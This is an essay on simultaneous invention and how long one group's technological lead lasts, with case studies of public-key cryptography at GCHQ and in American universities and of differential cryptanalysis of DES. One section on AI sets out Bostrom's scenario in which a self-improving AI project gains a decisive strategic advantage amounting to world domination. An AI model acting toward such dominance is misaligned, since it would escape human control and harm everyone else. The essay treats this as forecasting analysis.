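# Simultaneous invention and the length of technological leads

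## The argument from simultaneous invention to short leads

Simultaneous invention occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention, often close together in time. Observers have collected cases since the early nineteenth century, mostly to argue about whether science depends on rare individuals. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the same history to ask how long one laboratory can profit from having an idea first if its rivals would soon have it anyway.

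Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, the first example in Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* and in many similar lists. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to a passage by Brian Potter reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such a discovery a *multiple*. Its opposite is a *singleton*, a discovery that only one person or group made, as far as the record shows. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of multiples in 1922, with 148 entries according to the summary on AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* page. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its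 preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

Merton named two preconditions: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must have turned to the problem. He also noticed that the hypothesis fits its own history, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had each remarked on multiple discoveries and drawn much the same lesson from them.

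*Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his boldest claim, made in 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton reasoned that once one scientist publishes, others working on the same problem read the result and stop, so a discovery they would also have made looks like a singleton. As evidence, Merton noted that scientists keep quiet in the early stages of a project and rush into print to establish a claim, which makes sense only if they expect others to be pursuing the same discovery. He also pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

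This is good evidence that scientists believe their rivals are close, and they are well placed to judge. It cannot show that every lone discovery had a runner-up. That claim is also hard to refute, because the words "in principle" always allow a defender to suppose that publication cut a race short. The weaker claim, that multiples are common among important discoveries, is better supported. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found support for it in citation data, though not for the statistical model that Merton attached to it.

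### The premises

The inference from these cases to AI laboratories runs as follows.

1. An important idea comes within reach once certain foundations exist: earlier results, tools, and a problem that people recognise as worth solving.
2. Several groups hold those foundations at the same time.
3. So the *rediscovery lag*, the time between the first discovery of an idea and its next independent discovery, is short.
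4. So an *insight lead*, an advantage that consists in knowing an idea rivals do not know, is short.
5. So no single project pulls far ahead of the others.

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton supply material for the first two premises, and it is true almost by definition that an insight lead over the whole field ends when a rival finds the idea. The argument is weaker where it moves from "multiples occur" to "the lag is short", and from "rivals have the idea" to "rivals can do what the leader can do".

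### How short is the lag?

Discoveries can count as a multiple even if they are far apart in time. Merton included cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery someone else had made years before. In most of Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases, the discoveries fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, a popular account. A decade is a short gap in the history of science, but a company that had a decisive method to itself for that long would have an enormous lead.

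Publication also skews the historical record in two ways. It hides some multiples, because researchers who were close to a result give up when they see it in print. Merton built his case on these hidden multiples. Publication prevents slow rediscoveries too, because someone who would have needed another fifteen years reads the paper instead. Recorded multiples therefore include too many quick ones, and their typical lag is a poor guide to how long others would take to rediscover an idea that was kept secret.

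Merton warned against reading too much into the word "inevitable". He wrote that historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many people, and of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

The *hazard of rediscovery* is the chance per unit of time that someone else finds an idea, given that no one else has found it yet. Suppose that *n* rival groups search independently, each with the same constant rate *h* of finding the idea. The total hazard is then *nh*, and the average wait for the next discovery is 1/(*nh*). At a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is two years with five groups and ten years with one. A list of multiples gives neither *n* nor *h*, so it can't be used to calculate this wait. The model is crude, since the hazard should rise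 as foundations accumulate, but it explains why Merton objected to research funders who wanted to save money by backing only one team per problem. He argued that with few enough searchers, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for a long time. The same applies to an idea that only a handful of AI laboratories have the means to look for.

Merton's account of genius complicates this argument. He held that other people would eventually have made all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that each would have made only some of them. A rival who wants all the discoveries must wait until the last one is made. If a laboratory holds twenty unpublished ideas and competitors find most of them within a year, the remaining few may still give it an advantage for much longer.

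### Four ways a second group gets there

A short gap between two discoveries is evidence of a short lag only if the second group did not learn from the first. Discoveries are called "independent" in several situations, including some where the second group did learn from the first.

| Route | What the second group had | What a short gap is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rediscovery | No knowledge that anyone had done the thing | Others could reach the idea unaided |
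| Prompted rediscovery | News or a rumour that someone had done it, or nearly done it, but not how | Others could reach the idea once they knew that a solution existed |
| Shared-source discovery | The same recent stimulus or tool as the first group, such as the same talk or the same AI model | The stimulus put the idea within easy reach |
| Leak or theft | The idea itself, or a substantial part of it | Secrecy failed |

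Whether rediscovery is blind or prompted matters a good deal in practice, because a researcher who knows that a solution exists can justify spending a year looking for it. A laboratory that uses a new method only internally and reveals nothing about the results faces blind rediscovery. If it sells a product that shows the result but hides the method, rediscovery becomes prompted, because every competitor who tries the product learns that a solution exists.

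Shared sources create a different problem because they make it harder to count independent discoveries. If four teams heard the same lecture in March and published the same result in May, their papers mostly reflect the lecture and are weak evidence of how often unconnected groups converge. The papers may still be bad news for a team that hoped to stay ahead, because its rivals heard the lecture too.

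The table includes leaks and theft, though they are not rediscovery, because they end an insight lead just as surely and because an outsider who sees two similar systems appear a year apart often cannot tell how the second team got the idea. Leads could turn out to be short mainly because secrets get out, and the history of multiples would then do little to explain their length.

### Having the idea and having the capability

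A *capability lead* is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do or build. It can outlast an insight lead by years. A rival that has the idea may still lack the money, computing power, materials or skilled organisation to use it. It may also fail to recognise the idea's significance. Merton noted that published scientific findings often go unnoticed until someone uncovers them or makes the discovery again.

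The law can also lengthen a lead. Bell's lead of a few hours over Gray gave him no technical advantage. But Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought Bell's company in a dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

The capability lead can also be shorter than the insight lead, because a rival that never finds the leader's trick may reach the same performance with a different trick or by spending more. In that case, counts of rediscovery overstate how long the advantage lasts.

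### Why the length of a lead matters for AI

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate on this subject in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system would eventually improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours. He thought that algorithms mattered much more than hardware, and that AI systems differed so much in design that an improvement to one would be of little use to another and so would not spread.

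Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, through many innovations that spread widely. He argued that new technologies start out in many designs and then settle on a standard, after which improvements spread easily. He drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, in which he never saw the choice among reasonable architectures (a system's overall design) make a huge difference. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) quotes his remark that researchers had long wandered among designs, "mostly rediscovering variations on what others found before".

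Events have favoured Hanson on the convergence of designs. Most leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. But the transformer spread because Google published it, so its success does not show how long competitors would have needed to find it if Google had not. Even if progress comes from many small innovations, a laboratory could gain a long lead by hoarding a large number of them, a possibility that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has modelled.

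The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. (Bostrom's term "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, is unrelated to Merton's.) To gauge plausible gaps, he tabulated twentieth-century technology races. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States and trailed by about 60 months in missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. The United States put a person into space about one month after the Soviet Union. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant projects.

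These are capability leads, measured from one working device to the next, mostly between governments that watched each other closely. Bostrom pointed out that many of the laggards benefited from espionage and public information, that a demonstration of feasibility encourages imitators, and that fear of falling behind spurs them on. The table is therefore a fair guide to how long one superpower could stay ahead of another that was trying hard to catch up, but it doesn't measure how long rediscovery takes without knowledge of the first success.

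Bostrom also denied that a short lag is enough to keep projects level. How far ahead a leader is depends on the speed of progress as well as on the lag. In one of his scenarios, an AI project needs a year to go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a crossover point, where the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and progress is much faster in the last three months. If one project starts six months before its rival, the rival is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The six-month lag, which would have mattered little in a slower race, gives the leader a decisive advantage.

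He added that a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach even if it can watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter in Grace's online reading group on the book, asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Daniel Filan replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computing resources. Filan's reasons are sound, but these obstacles would probably delay a competitor of similar size by months at most. Computing resources could be the whole difficulty for a much smaller competitor.

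In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a conclusion close to Hanson's without relying on rediscovery. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them to a large market than by keeping them to themselves. He added that a small group that does keep an advance to itself will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the advance is enormous. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a team with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. Another commenter, Diego Caleiro, objected that a group might dominate the world without outproducing it, by controlling a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as its armies.

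Bombs and rockets may be the wrong comparison for AI, because a country that learns how they work must still build factories and test sites. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions, which require no new physical infrastructure, might be a closer comparison. His example was public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers worked out in secret several years before academic researchers published it.

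## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ and in American universities, 1970–1977

Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient. The key might be a list of random numbers or the setting of a cipher machine, and someone had to deliver it by a safe route, such as a courier. If every pair of users has its own key, the number of keys to deliver grows quickly with the size of the network, from 45 for 10 users to 499,500 for 1,000 users.

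By the late 1960s, senior British officers expected small, cheap radios to put every soldier in constant contact with an officer, but they could not see how to supply the encryption keys. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), the military put the problem to James Ellis at the beginning of 1969. Ellis worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), which protected government communications as part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. He called his answer non-secret encryption, but cryptographers now call it public-key cryptography. The recipient hands out one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it.

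### Ellis's existence proof

At first Ellis thought the problem had no solution, because it seemed that a recipient in the same position as an eavesdropper could not read what the eavesdropper couldn't. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987, Ellis recalled that a Bell Telephone report of October 1944 changed his mind. Its unnamed author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows exactly what he added and can subtract it. Because the recipient takes part in the encryption, the sender needs no key.

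Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same could be done with ordinary enciphered text, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) treats a cipher machine as a look-up table that lists an output for every possible input. The proof uses three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and holds even if the eavesdropper has copies of them all.

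1. The recipient picks a random key *k*, looks it up in M1 and sends the result, *x*, to the sender.
2. The sender finds the message *p* in column *x* of M2 and sends back the entry there, *z*.
3. The recipient goes to column *k* of M3 and reads off *p* at row *z*.

Suppose the recipient's key is 4 and M1 turns it into 9. The sender, whose message is 6, looks at row 6 in column 9 of M2, finds a 2 and sends it. The tables are arranged so that column 4 of M3 undoes column 9 of M2, so the recipient looks at row 2 of that column and finds the 6. An eavesdropper who has seen the 9 and the 2 can search column 9 of M2 for the 2, or M1 for the 9, but the entries are in random order. If the message and key are each 100 bits long, either search covers 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

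Ellis readily admitted that nobody could build such tables. He claimed only that the idea was not contradictory, so no theorem could rule it out and it was worth looking for a compact formula that behaved like the tables. He thought one probably existed. His superiors agreed that his reasoning was sound but could not think of a way to use it. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a suitable formula for three years without success.

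### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after starting a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, described Ellis's problem to him as a curiosity. Cocks solved it that evening, and told Singh it took no more than half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he attributes his success partly to Patterson stating the problem mathematically and partly to not knowing how many people had already failed.

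Cocks (1973) describes the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November. The example below uses numbers far too small to be secure.

1. The recipient picks two primes, *P* = 5 and *Q* = 7, and sends their product, *N* = 35.
2. The sender, whose message is 2, raises it to the power *N* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Since 2^35 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35, the ciphertext is 18.
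3. The recipient finds a number *P′* for which *PP′* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *Q* − 1. Here 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 when divided by 6, so *P′* = 5. In the same way 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 4, so *Q′* = 3.
4. The recipient computes 18^5 modulo 7 and 18^3 modulo 5, where "modulo" means that only the remainder counts. Both come to 2. The only number from 0 to 34 with a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, the original message.

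Decryption relies on Fermat's little theorem, by which raising a number to the power of a prime *Q* leaves it unchanged modulo *Q*. So 2^35 is the same as 2^5 modulo 7. Raising that to the power *P′* gives 2^25, which is the same as 2 modulo 7 because 25 is one more than a multiple of 6.

An eavesdropper who could factor *N* into its two primes could do all this too. Cocks estimated that factoring would take on the order of *N*^(1/4) steps, while the legitimate users would need roughly the square or cube of log *N*. For a 100-digit *N*, the fourth root is about 10^25, and the cube of the natural logarithm is about 12 million.

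Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published essentially the same system in 1977, now called RSA after their initials. The recipient chooses an exponent *e* and publishes it along with *N*. The private key is a number *d* for which *de* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1). Cocks's scheme is the special case *e* = *N*. In the example, *e* is 35 and (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1) is 24, so *d* can be 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1. Dividing 18^11 by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Choosing a small *e* makes encryption faster, but Ellis was right to call the differences between the schemes superficial.

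### Williamson's two methods

Cocks explained his scheme to Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also joined GCHQ. Williamson didn't believe it worked, so he took the problem home, against the rules, to look for the mistake, and found a second method instead.

*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes a method that sends a message in three transmissions. The sender raises the message to a secret power *k* and sends it. The recipient raises the result to another secret power *l* and returns it. The sender then undoes *k* and sends it again, and the recipient undoes *l* and reads the message. It is like a box that travels first with the sender's padlock, then with both padlocks, then with the recipient's alone. This requires three transmitted bits for each bit of message, compared with two for Cocks's method.

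Williamson later found a simpler method, in which the two sides agree on a key and then use it in an ordinary cipher. Suppose everyone knows the modulus 23 and the base 5.

1. One side picks the secret number 6 and sends 5^6 modulo 23, which is 8.
2. The other picks 15 and sends 5^15 modulo 23, which is 19.
3. The first side computes 19^6 modulo 23 and the second computes 8^15 modulo 23. Both get 2, because both have computed 5 to the power 6 × 15.

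The key is 2, and it was never transmitted. To find it, an eavesdropper who has seen 8 and 19 would apparently have to work back from one of them to the exponent that produced it, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Cryptographers of the 1970s knew no practical way to do that for very large numbers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same exchange in "New Directions in Cryptography" in November 1976. Their version used a prime modulus, while Williamson's also allowed other finite fields.

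### The dates

Ellis's history lists the reports and papers on both sides, which makes it possible to measure a lag for each idea.

| Idea | GCHQ report | Public counterpart | Gap between papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
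| Three-pass exchange of a message | Williamson, 21 January 1974 | Ellis names none | – |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The three-month gap is misleading. Ellis wrote that Williamson reported the key exchange "much later than he thought of it", and Cocks's *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008) dates the idea to autumn 1974, about two years before Williamson reported it. Singh conflates Williamson's two methods and so dates the key exchange to the start of 1974. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson explains that he delayed because he had come to doubt the whole theory, as he could not prove that his first method was secure.

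The other gaps depend less on the choice of date. Cocks wrote his note within weeks of having the idea. Ellis had his idea in 1969, and Cocks dates Diffie and Hellman's first paper, "Multiuser Cryptographic Techniques", to January 1976, five months before they presented it at a conference in New York. The lag for the basic idea is between six and seven years, whichever date is used.

Ellis's lead shrinks to a little under five years if one counts Ralph Merkle, who reached the idea separately from Diffie and Hellman. In 1974, as a student at Berkeley and before joining Hellman's group at Stanford, Merkle devised a way to agree on a key using puzzles. One party sends a million puzzles, each of which takes about a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. The other picks one at random, solves it and replies with the serial number, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper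 has to solve half a million puzzles on average to find the right one, which takes about 500 billion steps, against roughly a million for each honest party. That margin is too small for most purposes, and Merkle later described the scheme as mainly of historical interest. But it showed, outside the classified world, that two strangers can agree on a secret while someone listens to every word, as Ellis had already established in secret.

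The 40-month lag between Cocks's note and RSA also needs careful interpretation, because the MIT group was working on a published problem. Diffie and Hellman had specified a public-key system without being able to build one, and the title of the MIT paper, "A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems", uses their terms. RSA was still a blind rediscovery of GCHQ's work, but for most of those 40 months hardly anyone outside the secret agencies was looking for such a system. The MIT group found one ten months after the problem became public. Publishing the problem sharply raised the hazard of rediscovery, even though GCHQ's solution stayed secret.

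Within GCHQ, the same step from Ellis's question to Cocks's answer took nearly four years, although Cocks himself needed only half an hour. Able people at the agency had worked on the problem for most of that time, but none of them thought naturally in terms of prime numbers. The number of people working on a problem is a poor guide to how soon it will be solved unless they are suited to it.

### What GCHQ did not find

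In October 1977 Merkle and Hellman presented a public-key system that, according to Ellis, nobody in the closed community had anticipated. It was based on the knapsack problem, in which one must find the numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. The recipient starts with an easy list of that kind, disguises it by multiplying every number by a secret factor modulo another secret number, and publishes the disguised list. The secret researchers lost little by missing this system, because Shamir broke the basic scheme in 1982.

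Digital signatures were a more serious omission. With RSA, the holder of the private key can sign a message in a way that nobody else could, and anyone can use the public key to verify who sent it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says that this never occurred to the British, whose military customers already knew and trusted the people they communicated with. Cocks's account is consistent with this, since he lists authentication among CESG's worries about using the method and credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper with a solution. By early 1976, then, the outsiders were ahead on authentication, although they were behind on practical encryption.

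Ellis had set out to solve the problem of managing keys, and in his 1970 report he described setting keys at a distance as a "very profitable use" of non-secret encryption. Schneier therefore overstates his case when he adds that the British did not see the method as an answer to that problem.

### Was the second discovery independent?

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied intelligence agencies, so a hint could in principle have reached an American university through the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA knew of the British work by the autumn of 1976. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the agency's history centre, describes a memorandum of 15 October 1976 in which an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, assessed the damage done by Diffie and Hellman. Arenth traced the use of discrete logarithms to a top-secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974, and concluded that non-secret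 encryption was no longer secret.

There is no sign of a leak, and several facts count against one. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. The NSA had a reason to claim otherwise, even if it might also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. It regarded their technique as classified, and its director tried to get a law passed to control such research, so proof of a leak would have helped its case. The researchers were also not on friendly terms with the agency, and publicly accused it of weakening the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use. When Hellman asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, they would not tell him.

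The NSA also reviewed and approved Rivest's application for the grant that later supported RSA. The agency's historians complained that the application's wording was too general for anyone to notice the threat. According to Bomgardner, Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's first paper in July 1976 and judged that they had little idea how to make their scheme work. Diffie and Hellman had the key exchange soon afterwards.

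The order of the discoveries is further evidence that the American researchers did not work from a leak. GCHQ found the factoring method before key exchange, while the Americans found key exchange first. Someone working from a leak would more likely have followed the British order. The Americans also had signatures, which GCHQ lacked, and varied the exponent, which GCHQ had not thought to do.

GCHQ staff read the open literature, so information could more easily have flowed into the agency than out of it. Williamson wrote up the key exchange two months after Diffie and Hellman presented their first paper, and his note cites an article from June 1976. The only evidence that he had the idea in 1974 is his colleagues' later recollections. Still, Diffie and Hellman's first paper contained no working method for him to copy, and the key exchange is a short step from his own report of January 1974.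 He probably had the idea first, but his priority is less well documented than that of Ellis or Cocks.

#### Doubts about the British claim

GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), a message to an internet mailing list, quotes CESG's explanation that it had held back Ellis's history in 1987 despite some academic interest. Managers had considered an announcement in 1984, but dropped the idea amid the furore over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. They changed their policy when Cocks was due to speak on RSA at a public conference, where somebody might have asked whether he had invented it. Cocks told the story on 18 December 1997, after Ellis had died on 25 November.

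GCHQ's claim to priority deserves suspicion because it surfaced twenty years late. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports objections from Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics. CESG had put an incomplete set of papers on the web and would not provide the originals, so historians could not check whether the dates or wording had been changed. Diffie nevertheless accepted the claim to parallel invention. He had heard rumours of it by 1982, when he travelled to Cheltenham, took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had invented non-secret encryption. According to Ellis's classified note of the meeting, he replied that Diffie had invented it.

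American documents have since answered most of Field's objection. Arenth wrote about Williamson's paper in 1976. In *CRYPTOLOG 103* (1986), an issue of NSA's internal magazine, a reviewer of Merkle's doctoral thesis corrected him on the history, writing that Ellis had conceived of public-key systems in 1970 and that Cocks had first proposed the system later known as RSA. Neither writer had reason to flatter GCHQ in a document not meant for the public. These documents do not confirm every line of the web versions, but they make it very unlikely that the story was concocted in the 1990s.

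#### Did the NSA have it first?

Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods before Diffie and Hellman, and in one version of the claim he said it was a decade before. *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, by Bellovin, collects the available evidence for this claim. Jim Frazer, a retired NSA official, said at a conference in 1993 that the invention grew out of a memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons that President Kennedy signed in June 1962. Bellovin suggests that the government wanted a record of who had ordered the use of a weapon, which is a natural use for a digital signature. He also mentions a secure telephone project that apparently used public-key methods and began in the mid-1970s, although he has found no citable source for that date.

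The evidence for Inman's claim is thin, and the NSA's own writers contradict it. The 1986 reviewer credited Ellis in a secret publication, where there was no need to hide an American discovery. The agency later honoured all three British cryptographers, and its *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* attributes the discovery to their work at GCHQ. If Inman was nevertheless right, GCHQ's work was a rediscovery, and the idea took about ten years to reach the open literature.

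### What the lead was worth

GCHQ gained almost nothing from being first. It studied the idea seriously and decided not to build it. Cocks still thinks that was correct, because the aim was to save money on distributing keys and the method would have needed slow, expensive special-purpose hardware. Williamson was more hopeful in 1976. He guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and that special hardware could easily keep up with a telegraph. But in the same note he admitted that he doubted the theory and lacked the background to follow the latest work on computational complexity. An academic in his position could have published the method and let others attack it.

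Secrecy also kept the idea from people on GCHQ's own side. Campbell cites a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties who first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 people in his field were using RSA in sealed monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site. Cocks also found out about RSA over lunch from *Scientific American*.

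GCHQ gained nothing commercially from its lead. Its managers had ruled out patents because an application would reveal the method and they doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to block them by making GCHQ's work public, but his superiors refused. The company that held the rights to RSA sold for $200 million in 1996.

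The case is therefore good evidence about insight leads but poor evidence about capability leads. Researchers with no access to GCHQ's work rediscovered its main ideas after about two years for the key exchange, a little over three for RSA, and about five to seven for the basic concept, depending on whether one counts Merkle. They did so when few people outside governments worked on cryptography. But GCHQ never turned its ideas into a capability that a rival could try to match. A government that had believed in the idea in 1973 and paid for the hardware might have had cheaper and more flexible secure communications several years before anyone else, but we can't tell from GCHQ's history how much further ahead that would have put it.

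The case may also be atypical of secret discoveries, because historians hear far more often about secrets that outsiders rediscovered than about those that nobody else found. Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly brings no further benefit, and GCHQ disclosed its work twenty years after the academics had published everything important. If nobody outside had found the idea, the reports would probably still be secret.

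## Differential cryptanalysis, known in secret for sixteen years

GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted between two and seven years, depending on the idea. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers from the same period, stayed secret for sixteen years. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main American cipher for civilian use, knew the method by 1974 and kept it quiet. Outsiders published it in 1990, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) gave the fullest account. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that a secret idea soon turns up elsewhere.

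### The cipher

A block cipher encrypts a message in blocks of fixed length, using a secret key that the sender and recipient share. IBM began work on one in the early 1970s, when a bank asked for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and a central computer. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, describes the design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The NSA gave IBM technical advice, and the US National Bureau of Standards adopted the cipher in 1977.

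DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16, for an attacker to try. The cipher splits each block into halves and puts them through 16 rounds of four steps each.

1. Copy one half and stretch the copy from 32 bits to 48 by using some bits twice.
2. Combine it with 48 bits of the key by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.
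3. Feed the result, six bits at a time, into eight substitution boxes, or S-boxes. Each S-box is a fixed look-up table that turns six bits into four.
4. Shuffle the 32 bits that come out, XOR them into the other half, and swap the halves.

The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. If they were linear, every bit of the ciphertext would be an XOR of certain message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations.

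### Following a difference through an S-box

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker follows two messages through the rounds and tracks the difference between them. An attacker who follows only one message gets stuck immediately, because unknown key bits alter the input to every S-box. When the same key bits are XORed into both messages, they cancel out of the difference, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input.

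A three-bit S-box is small enough to work through by hand.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 001 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 010 |

Four pairs of inputs differ by 010, meaning in the middle bit only.

- 000 and 010 give 001 and 011, which differ by 010.
- 001 and 011 give 000 and 100, which differ by 100.
- 100 and 110 give 101 and 111, which differ by 010.
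- 101 and 111 give 110 and 010, which differ by 100.

The output difference is 010 for half the pairs and 100 for the other half. Repeating this calculation for every input difference gives the table below, which shows how many of the four pairs produce each output difference.

| Input difference | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
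| 010 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker can use this unevenness to find a key. Suppose a device XORs a secret three-bit key into its input, applies the S-box, and XORs a second key into the output. The attacker submits 000 and 010 and gets outputs that differ by 010. According to the list above, the inputs to the S-box were 000 and 010 or else 100 and 110, in either order. The S-box input for 000 is the first key itself, so that key is 000, 010, 100 or 110. The attacker then submits 000 and 001 and gets a difference of 101. Only the inputs 110 and 111 produce that difference, so the first key is 110 or 111, and only 110 was also among the four earlier candidates.

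The S-boxes of DES are uneven in the same way. In an example Coppersmith takes from Biham and Shamir, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100. Eight of the 16 possible output differences never occur among these pairs, and 0010 occurs for eight of them. An even spread would give two pairs to each output difference.

### Chaining the rounds

With the full cipher, the attacker sees the difference between the messages and the difference between the ciphertexts, but not the differences at the steps inside, so the attack relies on guessing them.

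1. The attacker picks a starting difference and predicts a likely difference after each round.
2. Multiplying the probabilities for all the S-boxes whose two inputs differ gives roughly the share of pairs that will follow the whole pattern.
3. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt enough pairs for some to follow it, and discards those whose ciphertexts rule it out.
4. For each remaining pair, the attacker works out which key bits in the last round fit the prediction, as in the small example. Pairs that followed the pattern always include the true key among the candidates. The other pairs point to more or less random keys, so the true one comes up most often.

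In the best pattern for DES, three neighbouring S-boxes receive different inputs in every second round but still give identical outputs. The probabilities of a match are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. The next round then has no differences in its input, and the pattern can start again. Biham and Shamir found ways around the first and last few rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only twelve of the 16. Differences enter S-boxes in six of those twelve, so the probability of the whole pattern is about (1/234)^6, or 1 in 1.6 × 10^14.

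### What Biham and Shamir published

Biham and Shamir reported in July 1990 that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds in fewer than 2^56 operations. Their first attack on all 16 rounds was slower than trying every key.

Biham and Shamir soon improved the attack. The version in their 1993 book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, requires 2^47 chosen plaintexts to break the full cipher. These are messages that the attacker selects and the target encrypts. A simple test discards more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts as they arrive. Analysing the remaining 2^36 takes about 2^37 steps, far fewer than an exhaustive search would need.

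The attack was a theoretical breakthrough but hardly a threat to banks. A machine that encrypted a million blocks a second would need about four and a half years to process 2^47 of them, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted under one key. Coppersmith also objected, fairly, to comparing 2^47 with 2^56, because an attacker can try keys on his own computers but must get someone else's machine to encrypt the chosen messages.

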